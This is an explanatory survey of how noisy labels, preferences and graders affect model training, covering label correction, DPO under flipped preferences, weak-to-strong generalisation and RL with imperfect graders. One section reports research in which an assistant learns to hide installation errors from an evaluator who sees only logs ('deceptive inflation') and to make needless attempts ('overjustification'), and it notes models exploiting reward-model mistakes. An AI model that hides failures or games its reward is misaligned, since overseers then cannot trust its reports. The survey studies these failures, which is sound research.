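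Correcting labels can change a ranking more when the models' scores are close. Corrected labels for part of ImageNet-Hard moved models in the top ten by at most two places and changed the best model's accuracy by about one point. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on the task of identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, points out that a few per cent of wrong labels can decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of one another. To address this, it used models to select 363 doubtful labels for human reviewers, who changed 211 of them.

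That kind of review can correct only the labels a detector selects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) reports that even the best detectors missed up to 66% of the errors in the pedestrian labels of a well-known set of street photographs. Rechecking every label is more thorough but still imperfect. Fourteen experts re-annotated part of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found a few inconsistencies in the re-annotated version.

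## What can be learned from imperfect human preferences?

A label is hardest to call wrong when it records a preference. To train a chatbot, developers show annotators two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Each comparison is an ordinary example with two possible labels, but nobody has an answer key, and two careful people may choose differently. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. This also pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

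### What disagreement reveals

The standard noise model for comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a true reward r and that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

People prefer the better reply 73% of the time when the gap in reward is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Disagreement therefore helps to measure the gap. If 88% of people prefer A, the gap is 2, but if everyone preferred A, the comparisons would show only that the gap was large. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover the gaps but not the rewards themselves, because adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change anyone's choice.

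Random flips distort this measurement. If annotators also click the wrong button 20% of the time (η = 0.2), the 88% becomes 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73%, and the fitted gap is about 1 instead of 2. Larger gaps shrink more, because no reply can win more than 80% of its comparisons. The fitted gap between two replies therefore cannot exceed ln 4 = 1.39, even if the true gap is 10.

The better reply in each pair still gets the higher fitted reward, but the compression can change which behaviour has the highest average. Suppose a cautious style always gets a reward of 0, while a bold style gets 1 in 90% of cases and −10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. If annotators compare each bold reply with a cautious one, the fitted rewards for the bold style are 0.57 and −1.39, which average +0.37. The learner would choose the bold style because the flips make its failures seem less bad than they are.

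A known flip rate makes the distortion reversible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the true gap from the fitted gap g:

true gap = ln[ (e^g − a) / (1 − a e^g) ], where a = η/(1 − η).

With g = 0.99 and η = 0.2, this gives a gap of 2. But a preference rate of 73% doesn't show whether the gap is 1 and annotators flipped no labels, or the gap is 2 and they flipped 20% of them. Comparing more replies can help, because gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time without flips, but only 79% of the time with 20% flips. This check works only if people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

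Wang and colleagues avoid the question by assuming in their training method that true preferences are certain, so all disagreement is noise. They prove that overestimating the flip rate is harmless under this assumption. It is not harmless under the Bradley–Terry model, where assuming 20% flips when there are none would turn a score gap of 1 into about 2, and any gap above 1.39 into infinity.

### How often annotators agree

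In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of replies. Two annotators who each independently gave the wrong answer 11% of the time would agree that often. Two annotators who never slipped would also agree that often if every pair had a reward gap of about 2. Language models used as annotators agreed on over 90% of the pairs, but models often share errors, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they were more accurate.

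Agreement is lower when there are more options or more people. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, and each chose a different label on 8%. Random guessing would have produced 6% and 38%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on about a quarter of the data.

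*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy labels in preference data at 20–40%. It counts a label as noisy if it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's choice. The figure therefore includes both careless mistakes and close calls on which another expert might have agreed with the annotator.

### Training on flipped preferences

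*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF normally penalises the language model for drifting from its starting version, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and drift gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β).

The reward gap between two replies is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed their relative odds. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until its probabilities fit the annotators' choices. With β = 0.5, a gap of 2 means training should multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by e⁴, or about 55. If 20% of the annotators' choices are flipped, the factor is only about 7.

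Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise on DPO in two tasks, summarising posts and continuing conversations. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, corrupted the resulting labels and trained a smaller language model on them. They then measured the *win rate*, the share of requests on which the trained model's reply scored higher than the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above half at 45% noise, which helps explain why developers get useful results from such unreliable labels. Stronger drift penalties generally didn't help.

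If the flips are random and their rate is known, the loss that cancels flips in ordinary classification also works for preference comparisons. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies it to DPO, and the number of comparisons needed again grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². An older variant, conservative DPO, adds a multiple of the loss with the label reversed, whereas the corrected loss subtracts one. Adding it makes the model less confident but doesn't restore the true gap. In the example with a true gap of 2 and 20% flips, conservative DPO would reduce the fitted gap from 1 to 0.56.

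Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews from comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they used a separate reward model, correcting its loss raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94. The team had removed close pairs and flipped labels at random among the rest, so the noise matched the method's assumptions.

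Other methods try to find the flipped comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows that a single annotation is weak evidence of whether a label was flipped. Even if the true reward gap d is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every flip in a large data set requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of its size. For 10,000 comparisons, the gaps must be about 9, and people would almost never disagree about comparisons with gaps that large.

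Imperfect detection of flipped labels can still improve training. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed), and lower it when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. The trained model's win rate didn't fall as they raised the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30%. Another method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), scores how likely each comparison is to be flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair scored higher than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

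### Errors that all lean the same way

Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, but the errors in all three were random. People's errors may instead be systematic. An evaluator might prefer long replies to short ones, confident replies to hesitant ones, or replies that agree with the evaluator's opinions. If most evaluators share the preference, adding more evaluators only measures the biased score more precisely.

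This kind of error also does more damage as the optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a language model starts out writing unhelpful replies 50% of the time, concise good ones 45% and padded ones 5%. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, but evaluators like length and rate them 0, 2 and 3. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift gives these results:

| Drift penalty β | Share of padded replies | Average rating | Average true reward |
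|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 2.94 | 1.06 |

Mild optimisation mostly removes the unhelpful replies, which raises both the rating and the true reward. Stronger optimisation replaces the concise replies with padded ones. The rating keeps rising while the true reward falls, so tracking the rating would not reveal the decline.

Methods designed for random label flips can fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared several training methods on conversations where the flips depended on the length of the replies. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, which models the noise, did worse than plain DPO.

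In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues let the flip rate vary between comparisons. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the rate from features such as the two replies' average length and the difference in length. It alternates between updating this estimate and training the language model. They tested it on the HH_Golden data set, reversing the labels of pairs selected by a formula based on such features. Each cell of the table gives the model's accuracy at picking the better reply in clean test pairs, followed by its win rate against its starting version.

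| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | Correction for a single flip rate | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% / 87.0% | 96.8% / 77.3% | 99.6% / 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% / 34.1% | 96.7% / 82.8% | 99.2% / 88.9% |
| 40% | 58.6% / 26.9% | 56.8% / 54.1% | 98.8% / 78.6% |

With 10% of labels reversed, a model trained with plain DPO still picked the better of two replies 93.5% of the time, but it wrote worse replies than before training. Test accuracy on comparisons can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will write. The opposite happened on a second data set, UltraFeedback, where plain DPO with 40% of labels reversed produced an accuracy of only 51.9% but a win rate of 64.4%.

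FA-DPO had an advantage in these tests because the errors came from the kind of formula it fits. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate at 67%. The simulated errors also differ from those of an evaluator who prefers longer replies. Such an evaluator errs only when the shorter reply is better, but the simulation reversed the correct choice in the selected pairs whichever reply was longer. FA-DPO's flip estimate ignores which reply is longer, so it can't represent that bias. A method that represented it would need an assumption about how much of people's preference for length is a mistake, because the comparisons alone can't determine this.

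### When the evaluator sees only the log

Evaluators may also judge sensibly but see too little, like the mycologist who labels from photographs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who compare an AI system's actions from partial observations. It assumes that evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but base their choices on the reward they expect given what they saw.

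In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation 11 and a failed one −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −5 but leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

1. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.
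2. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.
3. Suppressing errors therefore earns an average rating of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.7. The honest attempt earns 3.5, because the evaluator sees its failures.

The assistant learns to hide errors, and more comparisons from this evaluator only reinforce the lesson. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

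The incentive to hide errors disappears once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. An evaluator with 90% suspicion would value the resulting log at −4.4. An honest attempt at the installation gets −2.5, so the assistant learns to make one, even though it will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if what happened fully determines the observations, and the truly best policies don't get the best ratings, then a policy that gets those ratings but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

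The learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. It can then treat a rating as the average reward across the possible explanations of the log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. When the learner modelled the evaluator's beliefs, it chose the right action in three of them.

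In two of those three, the task was to install Python and then the NumPy package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log, so the evaluator can't distinguish a silent success from no attempt. But the learner can work out the value of no attempt from other logs that have only one explanation, and then solve for the value of a silent success.

The CUDA example can't be solved this way, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their rewards. Rewards of 11 and 11 fit the data, but so do 1 for an open success and 21 for one with errors suppressed. A learner that settled on the second pair would keep suppressing errors. In general, comparisons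 can't distinguish two sets of rewards if, apart from a constant, both give the same average under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. This ambiguity explains the one failure in the tests. It was also present in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues therefore attribute to luck.

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as there is no ambiguity of this kind. A harder problem is that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

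### Limits on the total corruption

Several recent theorems bound the damage from bad feedback without specifying why the feedback is bad. They measure the damage as *regret*, the total reward a learner loses over K rounds compared with always using the best policy. Each theorem assumes some limit on how wrong the feedback can be.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources, such as annotators or reward models, that each compare the same two outcomes in every round. A source's probability of preferring the first outcome may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences can add up to at most ω over all K rounds. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, their algorithm has a regret of

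√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 100, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves the second at 100. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with a regret of up to order ω√K. Here that is 10,000, or a constant loss in every round.

A fixed budget is a strong assumption. If every source leans towards long replies by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 0.05K and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The average loss per round then never falls to zero, just as averaging cannot remove a bias that all sources share.

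*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead allows an adversary to see each correct label and flip up to C of them. The learner must know an upper limit on C in advance. Before seeing each label, it gives the comparison less weight if it is still very uncertain about it, since a false label can do the most damage there. The learner aims to maximise the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The part of the regret bound due to ordinary randomness is proportional to 1/√α, and the part due to flips is proportional to 1/α. Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes instead of all of them therefore multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

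Luo and colleagues allow a fixed share of labels to be flipped, even if the flips depend on the features. But they assume that rewards are linear in the features, that typical reward gaps grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the first fit to the noisy labels already points in roughly the right direction. The theorem doesn't cover a bias strong enough to violate that last assumption.

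Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, don't need to assume a limit on how wrong their reward models are, because they use them only to suggest which replies to try. They judge these suggestions using human comparisons, which they assume follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A good reward model reduces regret early in training, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which one is good.

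## Can a student do better than the teacher who labelled its data?

A learner can outperform a teacher whose mistakes are random, because with enough labels it can still find the true rule. A teacher who lacks knowledge or ability makes mistakes that follow a pattern, which the learner may copy.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when a student becomes more accurate than the weaker teacher that labelled its data.

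### The 2023 experiments

The design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy to hope for (the ceiling).

The *performance gap recovered* is then

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

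In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINO, a newer vision model. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, 7.6 points above AlexNet, and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, 18.3 points above. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore achieved 7.6/18.3 = 42% of the improvement over AlexNet that correct labels gave.

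The main experiments used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst on reward modelling, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

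The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Networks that train for many passes learn the true pattern early and memorise individual wrong labels later, but these students had not seen any example twice, so they must have been learning the teacher's consistent errors. Stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

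Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the added term did slightly worse than ordinary training. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved results on chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. The research group EleutherAI later tried several other methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of the confidence loss.

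### Inherited and filtered error

Later theory has explained part of how a student can improve on its teacher. Suppose a student has to predict how many milligrams of toxin a mushroom contains, and the true amount depends only on the species. The student's only input is the species, so training with squared error makes it predict the average of the teacher's labels for each species.

The teacher, working from photographs, overestimates by 3 mg in bright light and underestimates by 1 mg in shade. Half the photographs of each species show bright light, so the teacher's mean squared error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. Its errors average +1 mg within each species, and the student learns this average error, which has a mean square of 1. The rest of the teacher's error is 2 mg up or down, with a mean square of 4. Training filters it out because it averages to zero within each species.

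The same split works for any student that fits a linear rule by least squares with plenty of data. One part of the teacher's error is itself a rule that the student can represent. The other part is uncorrelated with every such rule. If the student can also represent the truth,

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part, and student's error = inherited part.

The student's gain therefore equals the filtered part, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. This quantity is called the *misfit*, and it depends only on those predictions and labels, so a learner can measure it without any correct labels. In the example, the student differs from the teacher by 2 mg on every mushroom, so the misfit is 4.

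*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved a more general version. The student's class of rules must contain the true rule and be *convex*, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of any two of its rules. If the student finds the rule in this class that best fits the teacher's labels, its gain is at least the misfit.

The proof treats rules as points and the mean squared difference between two rules as the squared distance between them. The teacher is T, the truth is C, and the student S is the point in the class closest to T. C is also in the class. If the angle at S between T and C were less than 90°, a small step from S towards C would lead to a point closer to T. That point would also be in the class, because the class is convex, so S would not be the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and by Pythagoras's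 theorem TC² is at least TS² + SC².

Charikar and colleagues tested this by predicting molecular properties such as solubility. They fitted only the last layer of a model pretrained on molecules, using labels from much smaller models. The student's gain over its teacher closely followed the misfit. They also proposed choosing among several teachers by picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. On one data set with eight teachers, the smallest difference was 0.90, and that teacher's student had the lowest true error, 1.07. If all the theorem's assumptions held, that error could not exceed 0.90, but a real student can't represent the truth exactly and has limited data. The rule also requires some correct labels to estimate each teacher's error.

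*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. Its guarantee covers a somewhat unusual student, whose prediction is a weighted average of several logistic regressions.

### Which mistakes a student copies

With enough data, fitting the student filters out almost all of the teacher's random errors. If the student has d adjustable weights and is fitted to n labels by least squares, its predictions retain about d/n of the errors' mean square, or 2% for 1,000 labels and 20 weights.

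More data doesn't correct a systematic mistake in the labels, and the student's error depends on what it can represent. If the mushroom record included the light as well as the species, the student could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly. Its error would then be 5 instead of 1, because it would have learned to predict more toxin for mushrooms in bright light.

Burns and colleagues saw the same effect in a small experiment with linear classifiers on a language model's features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The team then trained the student on correct labels that they had flipped at random to match the teacher's error rate, and the student was much more accurate than those labels.

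In a more extreme test on the language tasks, they added the teacher's answer to the text of each question, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to under 5% when the student was trained with the confidence loss.

### Equally accurate teachers, unequal students

A second mushroom teacher overestimates by 3 mg in bright light and by 1 mg in shade. Its mean squared error is also 5, but its errors average +2 mg, so its student has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 1 for the first teacher's student.

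Matters get worse if the student can't represent the truth. Suppose the amount of toxin also varies within each species, with a mean squared deviation of 2. No rule based on species alone can have an error below this floor, even with correct labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for a student of this kind

student's error = floor + inherited part,

so the student beats its teacher only if the filtered part exceeds the floor. The two students now have errors of 3 and 6, which are the figures in Li and Cai's own two-world example. One improves on its teacher's 5, and the other is worse than its teacher.

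The most accurate teacher can therefore be a poor choice. A teacher whose errors scatter 5 mg either side of an average of +0.1 mg has a mean squared error of 25.01, but its student inherits only 0.01 of that. A teacher that always overestimates by 2 mg has a mean squared error of only 4, but its student inherits all of it. Li and Cai prove that weighting several teachers according to their own errors can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor, when error is measured above the floor.

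Even unlimited unlabelled data can't always identify the right teacher. Li and Cai give an example that can be described with mushrooms. Let u, z and v represent a ring, scales and a foul smell, each +1 if present and −1 if absent, with all combinations equally common. The student's data omit the smell. Teacher A gives each mushroom the score 2u + z + v, and teacher B gives −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. Unlabelled data can't show whether the true score is ½u + v or its opposite, −½u − v.

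| Mean squared error | If the truth is ½u + v | If the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of A | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher B | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of B | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The mushrooms, the teachers' scores and the students are the same in both columns, so any method that uses only these leads to the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one. Averaging the two teachers' labels is a good hedge because it gives an error of 2.25 in both columns. The best possible mixture puts a weight of 5/8 on the better teacher and gives an error of 2. Without correct labels, no method can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both columns.

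A few correct labels are enough to supply the missing information because it is a single number, the average of the true score times u. This number is ½ in one case and −½ in the other. Someone who knew that these were the only two possibilities could tell which case holds from one correct label. A learner without that knowledge can estimate the number by multiplying each correct score by u and averaging the results. With 25 correct labels, the estimate has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

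In general, finding the best mixture of m teachers takes at most m − 1 such averages, no matter how many features the student has. With n correct labels, a learner can get within (m − 1)V/n of the best mixture's error on average, where V is a bound on the mean square of the labels. For five teachers and 400 labels, this gap is at most 1% of V. Li and Cai also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case without knowing more about how the teachers were trained.

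### When the student's error falls faster

More data for the teacher usually means better labels for the student. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether the student's error can also shrink at a faster rate than the teacher's as the teacher's data grows. In their model, teacher and student both compute many fixed random functions of the input and learn a weight for each, with a penalty on large weights. The teacher trains on n noisy labels that are right on average, and the student trains on new inputs labelled by the teacher. The analysis assumes that successive patterns in the inputs decline in both strength and importance to the true rule, each as a power law.

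For one choice of those power laws (α = 2 and r = ½ in the paper's notation), a well-tuned teacher's error is proportional to n^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as many labels reduce it 100-fold. If its penalty is too weak, the teacher keeps fitting the noise in its labels, and its error may not fall as n grows. A student with a suitable penalty, enough features and at least as many inputs as the teacher can still achieve the n^(−2/3) rate, because the student's penalty filters out the noise that the teacher has fitted.

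The successful student in this case is more restrained than its teacher, so the name "weak-to-strong" is awkward here. When the teacher has too few random functions, a student with more can also achieve a faster rate in some settings, even if the teacher's labels were free of noise. But if the teacher is already tuned as well as possible, no student trained only on its labels can improve the rate.

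### Learning when to trust the teacher

A student can also avoid inheriting its teacher's mistakes by training only on the labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activity at the last token of the answer. The network learns from a data set with known answers, such as one collection of exam questions, and then scores the teacher's answers to questions from another. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

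The table gives the accuracy of some of their students. The columns on the right compare training on equal numbers of randomly chosen teacher labels, trusted teacher labels and correct labels.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random choice | Trusted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
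| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In the first two rows, trusted labels did about as well as correct ones, but randomly chosen labels did nearly as well too. These students were already far more capable than their teachers, and most of the improvement came simply from training on the task.

The small Qwen teacher solved only 7% of the chess test puzzles, but about 95% of its trusted answers were correct. The student trained on those answers beat the one trained on correct labels. Better labels explain little of this, since replacing the wrong 5% with the official moves changed the student's accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The advantage came mainly from which puzzles it trained on. The trusted puzzles were easier, but an equally easy random selection didn't help the largest students, so difficulty alone can't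 be the reason. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used each trained student as the teacher of the next larger one, the 14B model reached 48.2%. For the OLMo2-13B student, however, trusted labels closed only about a fifth of the gap between training on random labels and training on correct ones.

The method needs a labelled source data set with the same format as the new task. A trust function trained on multiple-choice questions did worse when applied to chess. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects labels by agreement instead. Its teachers are automatic judges of the steps in a biological argument. A label counts as reliable if the judges agree about the step itself and tend to agree about the 20 most similar steps. Like the Dawid–Skene method, this can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

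### From small teachers to people

People's mistakes may be easier for a large model to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, which suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to fit. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when future models learn from people, because those models will probably represent human behaviour well, including its errors. Their language students also had an advantage that a superhuman model might lack, since their pretraining text contained many examples of people doing such tasks well. The student in the photograph experiment did not have this advantage, because DINO's pretraining used no labels, but it still recovered 42% of the gap.

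A change in the data can also make the student inherit an error it would otherwise have filtered out. If every training photograph of the mushrooms were taken in bright light, the first teacher's labels would all be 3 mg too high. The student would learn this bias and have a mean squared error of 9 on mushrooms in any light, compared with the teacher's 5. Unrepresentative examples are a problem even when their labels are correct. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

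Li and Cai's exact formulas also require squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, as when a last layer is fitted by least squares to fixed features. But fine-tuning a whole network changes the features too, so what the student can represent changes during training. Their experiments all use artificial data and leave open how often accuracy and usefulness to a student diverge in practice.

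## Does reinforcement learning tolerate an imperfect grader?

Li and Cai's students learn from labels that a teacher has supplied in advance. Developers also train language models on marks for the models' own answers. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task several times, and a *grader* marks each attempt right or wrong. The grader may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program through *unit tests* (inputs with known correct outputs), or be another language model. This method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, avoids much of the ambiguity of human preferences, but its graders make mistakes too. A few unit tests may miss a bug. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares answers as text and might reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²).

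A grading mistake is a label error. The object x is now a question together with an attempted answer, c*(x) is 1 if the answer is correct, and the grader is the teacher. The grader rejects correct answers at a rate η₊ and accepts incorrect ones at a rate η₋. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the learner produces the examples, so a grader's mistake about an answer the model never gives is harmless. But if the model gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts, training makes that answer more common, and the same mistake occurs more often in later training.

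### From marks to updates

The algorithm behind most of the experiments is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass becomes +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
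4. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

If all eight answers get the same mark, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### When learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how wrong marks affect this procedure. Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad. A correct answer passes with probability 1 − η₊ and a bad one with probability η₋, so their average marks differ by

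J = 1 − η₊ − η₋.

Step 3 divides this difference by the standard deviation of the marks, s. For small updates, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −c J p²(1 − p)² / s,

where t is training time and c is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because the model needs both good and bad answers to compare, and because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to move.

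Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, good and bad answers pass equally often, so the marks carry no information. If J is negative, bad answers pass more often than good ones and their share rises towards one. J also governs class-conditional noise, where the usual condition η₊ + η₋ < 1 means that J is positive. For the optimistic teacher of the mushrooms, J was 0.4.

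Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Suppose a grader rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 20% of bad ones, so J = 0.5. When half of the model's answers are bad, learning is about half as fast as with a perfect grader, according to the equation. When only 1% are bad, it is about nine times slower. By then a perfect grader's marks hardly vary, which makes s small and speeds up learning, but the noisy grader's marks still vary because it rejects 30% of the correct answers. From that point, the share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/t with the noisy grader, instead of 1/t², so reducing it a hundredfold takes 100 times as long instead of ten times.

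The end point also stays the same only if training does not penalize the model for drifting from where it started. With a penalty, training settles where the effect of the grader's marks balances the penalty, and a less reliable grader leaves the model closer to its starting point.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the marks at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

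| J | Correct answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The reversal at zero is clear. The unchanged end point is still only theoretical, because training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were well behind the clean one. The equation may also explain why the two graders with J = 0.3 had different results. At the model's starting accuracy, a grader whose only mistake is rejecting correct answers scores almost every answer 0, so s is small and learning starts more than twice as fast as with a grader whose only mistake is accepting wrong ones.

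### Training on incorrect answers

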